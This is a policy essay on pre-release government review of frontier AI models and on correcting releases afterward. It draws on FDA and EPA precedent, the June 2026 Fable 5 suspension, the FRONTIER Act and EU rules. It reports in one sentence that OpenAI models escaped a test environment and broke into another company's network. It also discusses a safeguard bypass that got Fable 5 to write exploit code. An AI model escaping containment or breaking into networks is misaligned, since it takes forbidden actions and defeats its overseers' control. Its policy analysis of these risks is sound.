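If the clock stops while the agency waits for a developer's documents, each side is responsible only for the delay it causes. But an agency that is running late could ask for another document on day 29 to gain time. The law could prevent most of this by listing in advance what a developer must supply and stopping the clock only when something on the list is missing.

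A law that bars release until the agency decides favours caution, but it also helps competitors whose models are already on sale. The agency has little reason to hurry, and officials could use the delay to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

In the previous section's invented example, one model in ten was dangerous, and a wrongful release was 100 times as bad as a month's needless delay. Counting that delay as 1, if reviewers have learned nothing about a model by the deadline, releasing it has an expected harm of 10, while holding it for another month has an expected harm of 0.9. The extra month is worthwhile if a wrongful release is at least nine times as bad as the delay, assuming reviewers can finish in that month.

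### OpenAI's proposal for late reviews

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026, is the main proposal for deemed clearance in AI. CAISI would evaluate the capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk of the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set the deadline, and OpenAI does not suggest how long it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

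OpenAI wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases improved versions often and learns from each one. It also objects to making one institution the gatekeeper, and wants developers to be free to share models with other testers before or during CAISI's review. Under its plan, evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, as a safeguard against constant delays. But OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide when CAISI is ready, and Congress could write a start date into the law and then fail to fund the agency.

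In its critique, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. A precautionary rule normally holds a product back when the regulator is too busy to check it, but this requirement would let the product go on sale. The institute suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. It accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but the remaining checks, disclosure and liability for severe harm, can't undo a catastrophe.

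CAISI couldn't block a model's release even if it met the deadline, but missing the deadline would still deprive the public of information. That loss is serious because the plan relies on developers publishing CAISI's findings, and an unfinished evaluation may not have any. Congress could reduce the loss by requiring the developer to announce that the review was incomplete and requiring CAISI to finish it and publish the results after release.

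The phrase "other constraints" should also be narrower, since it could cover delays the developer caused. OpenAI does propose one incentive to cooperate: federal agencies shouldn't use frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation. A company that wanted government customers would then have a reason to let CAISI finish, unless someone else's evaluation also counted.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. He also wants any decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

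### How many reviews would be late

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year, the figure that the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act also proposed.

CAISI's 40-odd completed evaluations don't show that it could handle 40 full reviews a year. It had only a week with each of two recent Claude models. At a week each, 40 evaluations would take one team 280 days, which is enough time for about nine 30-day reviews.

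Suppose CAISI had three teams, each with the 13 people that the 30-day test plan requires. Working without a break, they could finish 3 × 365 / 30, or about 36 reviews a year. If developers submitted 50 models in a year, at least 14 reviews would be unfinished.

The real number would probably be higher, because models don't arrive at convenient times. A 30-day review with a 30-day deadline has to start immediately, so any model that arrives while every team is busy will be late. Telephone engineers faced the same problem with calls that arrive when every line is in use. If models arrive at random and teams take on only reviews they can finish in time, their formula gives:

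share late = (a^c / c!) / (1 + a + a^2 / 2! + … + a^c / c!)

Here c is the number of teams, and c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1. The letter a is the average number of reviews that would be under way if no review had to wait for a team, which is 50 × 30 / 365, or about 4.1. The staff costs in the table assume $300,000 per person per year, including overheads.

| Teams | Staff | Yearly staff cost | Late reviews if no team is ever idle | Late reviews if models arrive at random |
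|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | $11.7 million | 14 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| 5 | 65 | $19.5 million | 0 | 10 of 50 |
| 8 | 104 | $31.2 million | 0 | 2 of 50 |

Three teams would use more than three quarters of CAISI's current budget, leaving the rest for computing and all its other work. With $100 million, CAISI could afford eight teams, if it could hire them. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that even with that budget, CAISI's main difficulties would be competing with industry for experts and setting up classified computing.

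Random arrival is only an approximation. Companies may release models at around the same time to avoid falling behind one another, which would lengthen the queue. Several months' notice, as in the EU, would let the agency spread out the work.

Shorter reviews for minor updates would also help. If half of the 50 models needed only 14 days, the work would fall from 1,500 team-days to 1,100, almost exactly what three teams can do in a year. But the teams would have no spare time, so some reviews would still be late.

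An extension solves a temporary rush but not a permanent shortage of screening teams. If 14 more models join the queue every year than leave it, 28 will be waiting after two years, and three teams would need about nine months to clear them even if no new ones arrived. Deemed clearance would hide the same shortage, because models would go on sale instead of waiting in a queue.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

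The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since a 1992 law. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide most applications on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and ten after 1997. If the agency misses a deadline, the drug doesn't automatically go on the market, but the agency risks losing fee income.

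*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. In the first results, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn by the FDA or given a new "black box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, compared with 3% of the others.

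The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He released the data and corrected the rates to 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). The ten-percentage-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, so correcting a few more records could change the result noticeably.

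A later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the 1992 law. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak moved with it, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

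The team then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA rushed the final stages, such as writing warning labels and consulting outside advisers. Some FDA staff had told government inspectors as much in 2003. But drugs whose evidence is hard to assess may take longer to review and cause more problems later, regardless of the deadline. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure and acknowledged that others might remain.

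The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had disputed the first study, also challenged the second. In *Time Enough for Safety*, he, Schick and Lanthier argued that it left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear errors. With corrected data, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

But other researchers have found a similar pattern. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) describes a study in which Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Treatments approved near a deadline had 1.90 times the rate of later safety problems. Those reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, probably because easy cases finish early, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the cause.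 Only three of the 123 safety problems were withdrawals, which suggests that estimates like 6.92 depend on very few cases.

Regulators also seem to rush when no formal deadline is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice its share if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported harms, including deaths. December's drugs didn't appear harder to review, so difficult cases are a less likely explanation for the pattern. The researchers couldn't measure how much patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner, so they caution that faster approval may still have done more good than harm.

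Giving reviewers more time with the same data may not have prevented many of these problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen most of them from the data available before approval.

Together, the studies provide strong evidence that deadlines change when an agency decides, and weaker evidence that they make its decisions worse. The harm to decisions is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

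The evidence on timing should apply to AI, since any agency judged by its punctuality has a reason to finish pending reviews by the deadline. The effect on quality could be larger for AI than for drugs. Companies finish their drug trials before they apply, so the FDA's deadline mainly limits how long reviewers have to study the results. An AI reviewer has to run many of the tests during the review, so a deadline also limits how much evidence the reviewer can gather.

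Deemed clearance would add a risk that the FDA's system doesn't have, because a model would be released if CAISI's review ran late, whereas a drug stays off the market until the FDA finishes. We therefore can't use the FDA's numbers to predict how many dangerous AI models would get through. Collecting a sample of 337 reviewed frontier models will also take many years, so an agency should record from the start how close each decision was to its deadline.

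Congress also gave the FDA new money along with its deadlines. The agency expected to spend $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, about half of it from company fees, KFF Health News reported. With the 100 to 150 applications a year that Cohen and colleagues cite, that is roughly $5 million to $7 million each. If CAISI spent its whole budget on 50 reviews, it would have $300,000 for each. Reviewing a drug application is a very different task from screening an AI model, but an AI law that sets deadlines should also provide new money for the reviews.

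### New chemicals before and after 2016

American chemical law offers a closer comparison, because its default rule changed. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act in the U.S. Code, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Before 2016, the EPA could use that time to demand tests, impose restrictions or stop production, but it didn't have to find the chemical safe. If it took no action, the company could go ahead. Denison (2016), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, reports from experience that people were stunned to learn this, because they had assumed the government checked new chemicals first.

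*The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (EPA, 2016) explains that, since a reform in June 2016, EPA must make a finding on each new chemical before it can go on the market. The review period remained 90 days, but a company could no longer go ahead just because EPA had not acted.

The change caused difficulties at first. It restarted the 90 days for chemicals already under review, though the EPA said it would try to meet the original dates. That October, the EPA promised "final or interim determinations" on new submissions within 90 days (EPA, 2016). Lawmakers should be careful about allowing interim decisions in an AI law, because such decisions could let an agency formally meet its deadline while the company is still waiting for an answer.

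Industry lawyers Bergeson, Engler and colleagues described most of the EPA's work under the reform as timely and balanced. But they argued that its reviews of new chemicals had kept more sustainable ones off the market, so customers continued using older chemicals that were often worse. The same could happen in AI if a long review delayed a model with better safeguards than the one people were already using.

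The EPA often had to judge chemicals without full test data. According to a U.S. Senate committee report from before the reform, the agency filled the gaps with computer models and data on chemicals of similar structure. A reviewer who ran out of time could likewise estimate an AI model's missing scores from those of similar AI models.

However, two AI models of the same size and design can have very different abilities because their developers trained them differently, as the mathematics scores of 13-billion-parameter models showed. Similar results on the tests that reviewers finished are therefore a better basis for an estimate than similar design. Even then, reviewers should use the estimate to decide which test to run next, not to clear a model that might be dangerous.

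Chemical law also illustrates why a late review matters more for models with published weights. Once one company has notified the EPA and started making a new chemical, others can generally make it without their own review, except for uses that the EPA has designated as significant and new. Such weights spread in a similar way, so a law could exclude models with published weights from deemed clearance, and require a new review when someone substantially changes a cleared model.

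### A default that depends on the results so far

A law can set different default rules for different unfinished reviews. By the deadline, reviewers will usually have completed the quick screen, which takes about a week of the 30-day plan. If the screen showed that the model was no more capable in any dangerous area than one that had already passed a full assessment, deemed clearance would be reasonable, because the remaining tests would be unlikely to change the decision and the developer would keep its launch date.

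If the screen found a large increase in a dangerous ability, or if reviewers couldn't complete it, the law could automatically extend the review by 30 days. A developer would then gain nothing by obstructing the screen. The review period would start only when the developer had supplied everything on the published list. The agency would have to publish the number of extensions and the reasons for them, so Congress could tell whether the agency was short of staff.

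When the extension ends, the agency should have to decide whether to hold the model for longer. To do so, it would need to give reasons that a court could review. If the agency still lacked the evidence to justify a longer hold, the developer could offer the model to a limited number of customers through its own service while testing continued, but couldn't publish the weights.

The agency might still rush its decisions in the last few days. Cohen and colleagues suggest a second review of some drugs approved in busy periods, before the approval becomes final. For AI, someone who hadn't worked on the original review could spend a day or two checking any clearance issued just before the deadline. That would add little delay and be most useful after a large increase in capability, when a hurried mistake could do the most harm.

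## Correcting a wrong decision after release

A reviewer who clears a model on day 30 may learn something on day 33 that would have changed the decision. So the law must specify who can restrict the model, on what evidence and for how long. The US government faced this problem in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and had no law written for it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

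| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| June 26 | The department lets about 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again |
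| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that didn't rule out narrower bypasses, such as the one in the Amazon report, and Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguards could prevent them all. Sexton adds that the officials who received the report hadn't taken part in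 the earlier evaluations. Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing a model, so a finding that looked minor to the company alarmed the officials.

Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that the officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't agree to withdraw anything. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

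Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the suspension looks like a false alarm. But most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the finding, and the government hasn't published its evidence. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the suspension and considered both sets extraordinarily strong.

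Anthropic had to add a new filter to get the model back. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials had at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. No developer could honestly give that guarantee. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American law required that approval. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

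### Secret standards and unequal treatment

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about exports to China (Just Security). It is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. In July, the head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

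Senator Kirsten Gillibrand led the August 4 letter, which Warner and three other Democrats also signed. Her office summarises it in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators accepted that the security concern might have been real, but argued that even a justified intervention can do wider harm if its standards are opaque. They asked which standards and legal powers the administration was using.

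The government treated OpenAI more gently. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. OpenAI set the general release for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), so the preview lasted 13 days.

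Timing explains the difference better than the test results do. OpenAI had no customers to cut off, so it could agree to a delay without much harm, while Anthropic had to disconnect a product it had already sold. The British institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, whereas nobody had found one for Fable 5. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 was the riskier model, because OpenAI worked to repair each jailbreak and the two sets of tests weren't identical. Sexton also raises the possibility that officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Outsiders can't rule that out without a published standard.

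Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, and is drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools can already do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator could adopt a similar scale and publish the score at which it would act. It shouldn't leave the scoring to the developer, because the result on the first criterion depends on which rival models the scorer chooses for comparison.

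### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised orders with a procedure. The procedure could start with an IVO's 72-hour referral, but the Commerce Secretary could also act without a referral, which matters because only the very largest developers would have an IVO.

The first step is a provisional order. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close. Suppose the bill had been law in June and the Secretary had served a provisional order on Anthropic on June 12. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets these deadlines:

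| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order to four congressional committees | June 15 |
| Developer applies for a hearing | June 22 |
| Secretary answers a request to lift the order, if the developer made it on June 12 | June 26 |
| Secretary decides after a hearing, if the developer applied on June 12 | July 12 |
| Provisional order expires (45 days) | July 27 |
| Final order expires (90 days), if the Secretary issued it on July 27 | October 25 |

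The procedure might therefore have been slower than the real negotiation, which ended on June 30. But it would have given Anthropic the reasons for the order, the information behind it and the conditions for lifting it, and it would have required the Secretary to justify the order at any hearing.

The order could also be narrower than June's. It can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could suspend Fable 5's help with security work until Anthropic installed a better filter, and leave its other uses available. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no proportionate remedies of this kind.

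Under the bill, no court could hear a challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension as long as June's could begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence was good enough. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might never see the reasons for a short suspension. Some delay in publication is sensible until the developer has fixed a flaw, but a law could require publication after that.

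Challenges to a final order go to the federal district court in Washington, which has to set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That seems intended to prevent another June 12, but it might not, because a narrow bypass probably isn't an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore cite a lesser security ground and use export controls again.

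The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves unclear whether help from rival models counts as publicly available. It covers help with weapons if that help is "not publicly available", and excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". If three rival models give the same help, a developer would argue that it is publicly available, and the Secretary would answer that rival models don't count. Congress should settle this in the text, because Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could do the same thing.

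### The European power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the case.

Unlike an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, a European restriction doesn't expire automatically after a fixed period. The power is also broader, because the Article doesn't require the risk to be catastrophic or imminent. The Commission could use it against a slower harm, such as a very popular model that keeps manipulating people. The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts.

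Expiry dates on suspensions are valuable because an official who has suspended a model has little to gain from lifting the suspension. To renew it, the official must defend it again with current evidence.

### What developers have to report, and when

Regulators can correct a decision only if they learn that it was wrong. The deadlines for telling them vary widely.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
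| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
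| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The Act only requires companies to report "without undue delay", and the Code sets the number of days they have.

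The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as an incident, so OpenAI would have had three days to report it. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report the escape there unless the models had also deceived the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

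Neither list includes a bypass that researchers find before anyone misuses it, so incident reporting would not have alerted the government to the Amazon finding. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. A law could require every covered developer to do the same, using a severity scale to exclude trivial findings.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can reduce the harm from a wrong release decision by giving a new model to a few people first. If the company that expects 100 million requests a month starts with a random 1% of its users for two weeks, it will receive about 500,000 requests. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests would occur about five times, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 99%. The 3,000 tests before release had a 3% chance of finding it. Releasing the model to all users for a month would produce about 1,000 such failures.

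A one-in-a-million failure has only a 39% chance of occurring at least once in the first stage. The company also has to notice it, which is easy for a crash but hard for dangerous advice that the user welcomes.

The choice of early users determines what the company learns. Vetted partners can show whether a model is useful and whether its filters block legitimate work, which OpenAI's preview was partly meant to find out. But they are the people least likely to attack the model, so a random sample of ordinary customers is better for finding misuse. Random selection would also answer an objection from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he said of the GPT-5.6 preview, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

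Companies can also adjust safeguards in stages. Anthropic told Axios that it had deliberately made Fable 5's filters strict at launch, and expected them to interfere with harmless work less often as testing continued. Starting strict is right because an overly strict filter annoys customers for a few weeks, whereas if the filter starts too loose, the model may help an attacker before the company tightens it.

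Monitoring has to continue after the last stage. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which is a drawback for customers who care about privacy. When OpenAI's systems flag suspicious activity, the company may review other relevant conversations on the same account. Such monitoring is important because attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after the fifth blocked attempt, the chance falls to about 5%.

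The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that developers should patch flaws in AI models as they would in any other software, instead of recalling the product. The comparison works well for a model on the developer's own servers, where a patch protects everyone at once without customers installing anything. It works less well when the flaw is a dangerous ability that the developer can't reliably block.

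### When a changed model needs a new review

Developers often update models, so a clearance may soon apply to a version no longer in use. Several laws and bills require a new report after a "substantial" change, but none defines the term well. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a significant change in how someone deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, because the developer needs the definition to find out whether an assessment is necessary. The definition also refers to deployment, not to the model's abilities, so it is unclear whether it covers further training that makes the model much better at hacking. The bill gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to write clearer criteria.

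Any general rule about changes to a model will have trouble with a series of small updates. If each update raises the model's score on a 300-question hacking test by three points, every single gain could be due to chance, but six of them add up to 18 points. Developers should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full assessment, not with the version just before it.

Requiring a review before every change to a safeguard would delay urgent repairs. Anthropic trained and installed its new filter within 18 days. If a 30-day review had been required first, the company would have had to keep the weaker filter for another month. A law should let developers strengthen safeguards immediately, with a check afterwards, but require a check before they loosen any.

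For everything else, a short list of triggers would be easier to follow than the word "substantial". A new review could be due when a quick screen shows a clear gain in a dangerous ability, or when the developer gives the model powerful new tools or plans to publish its weights. The first trigger would require running the quick screen after every round of further training. The screen takes about three working days once the tests are set up, so a company with monthly updates could manage it.

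### Published weights

None of these corrections works once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can't cut off people who run downloaded copies or add a new filter to those copies, and users can remove the safeguards with a little further training.

Legal orders have the same limit. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a suspended model and new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. A European recall would be just as hard to enforce against anonymous users, many of them outside the EU.

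The decision to publish weights is therefore the last one a regulator can influence, so the screening before it should be stricter. Reviewers should test the model without its safeguards, and after the extra training that a capable attacker could afford. They should allow large computing budgets, because users will have better tools in two years than testers have today.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by offering the model through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights. Customers could use it in the meantime, and the developer would learn about failures while it could still fix them.

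There are good arguments against making the screening of open-weight models too strict. Publishing a model that is no more capable than one people can already download adds little risk, so such models should need only a quick screen. Open weights also protect users from mistaken suspensions, because a regulator cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, even though this also prevents it from correcting a mistaken clearance. The legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued the government in June, claiming that the export controls threatened its existence because its developers were in Canada. Those developers could have kept working with a downloaded model.

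### Is later correction too late?

If a model does its harm gradually, correcting the decision early can prevent most of that harm. For example, if the harm is spread evenly over a year and someone suspends the model after 18 days, only about 5% of it happens. With the costs used earlier, that would raise the cutoff for holding the model back from about 1% to about 17%. Critics of relying on correction have a stronger objection when the harm is a catastrophe. They argue that correction is worthless then, because nobody can reverse a pandemic by suspending the model that helped cause it.

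Correcting a release decision can prevent a single disaster only if a warning comes first. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, may need months of laboratory work. If the company closed their account in the second week, they would lose the model's further help but keep the answers they had already received. A cyberattack can be over in hours, before even a 24-hour report is due.

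Even after strict testing before release, some mistakes will need correcting, because reviewers can't find every jailbreak or every one-in-a-million failure. But a developer shouldn't get a lighter review for promising to correct its mistakes unless it can show how it would learn of a danger before it causes harm. One way is to reward outsiders who report ways to bypass safeguards, as Anthropic began doing for Fable 5 after the suspension. Incident reports are less useful for this, because most of the events that trigger them are already failures.
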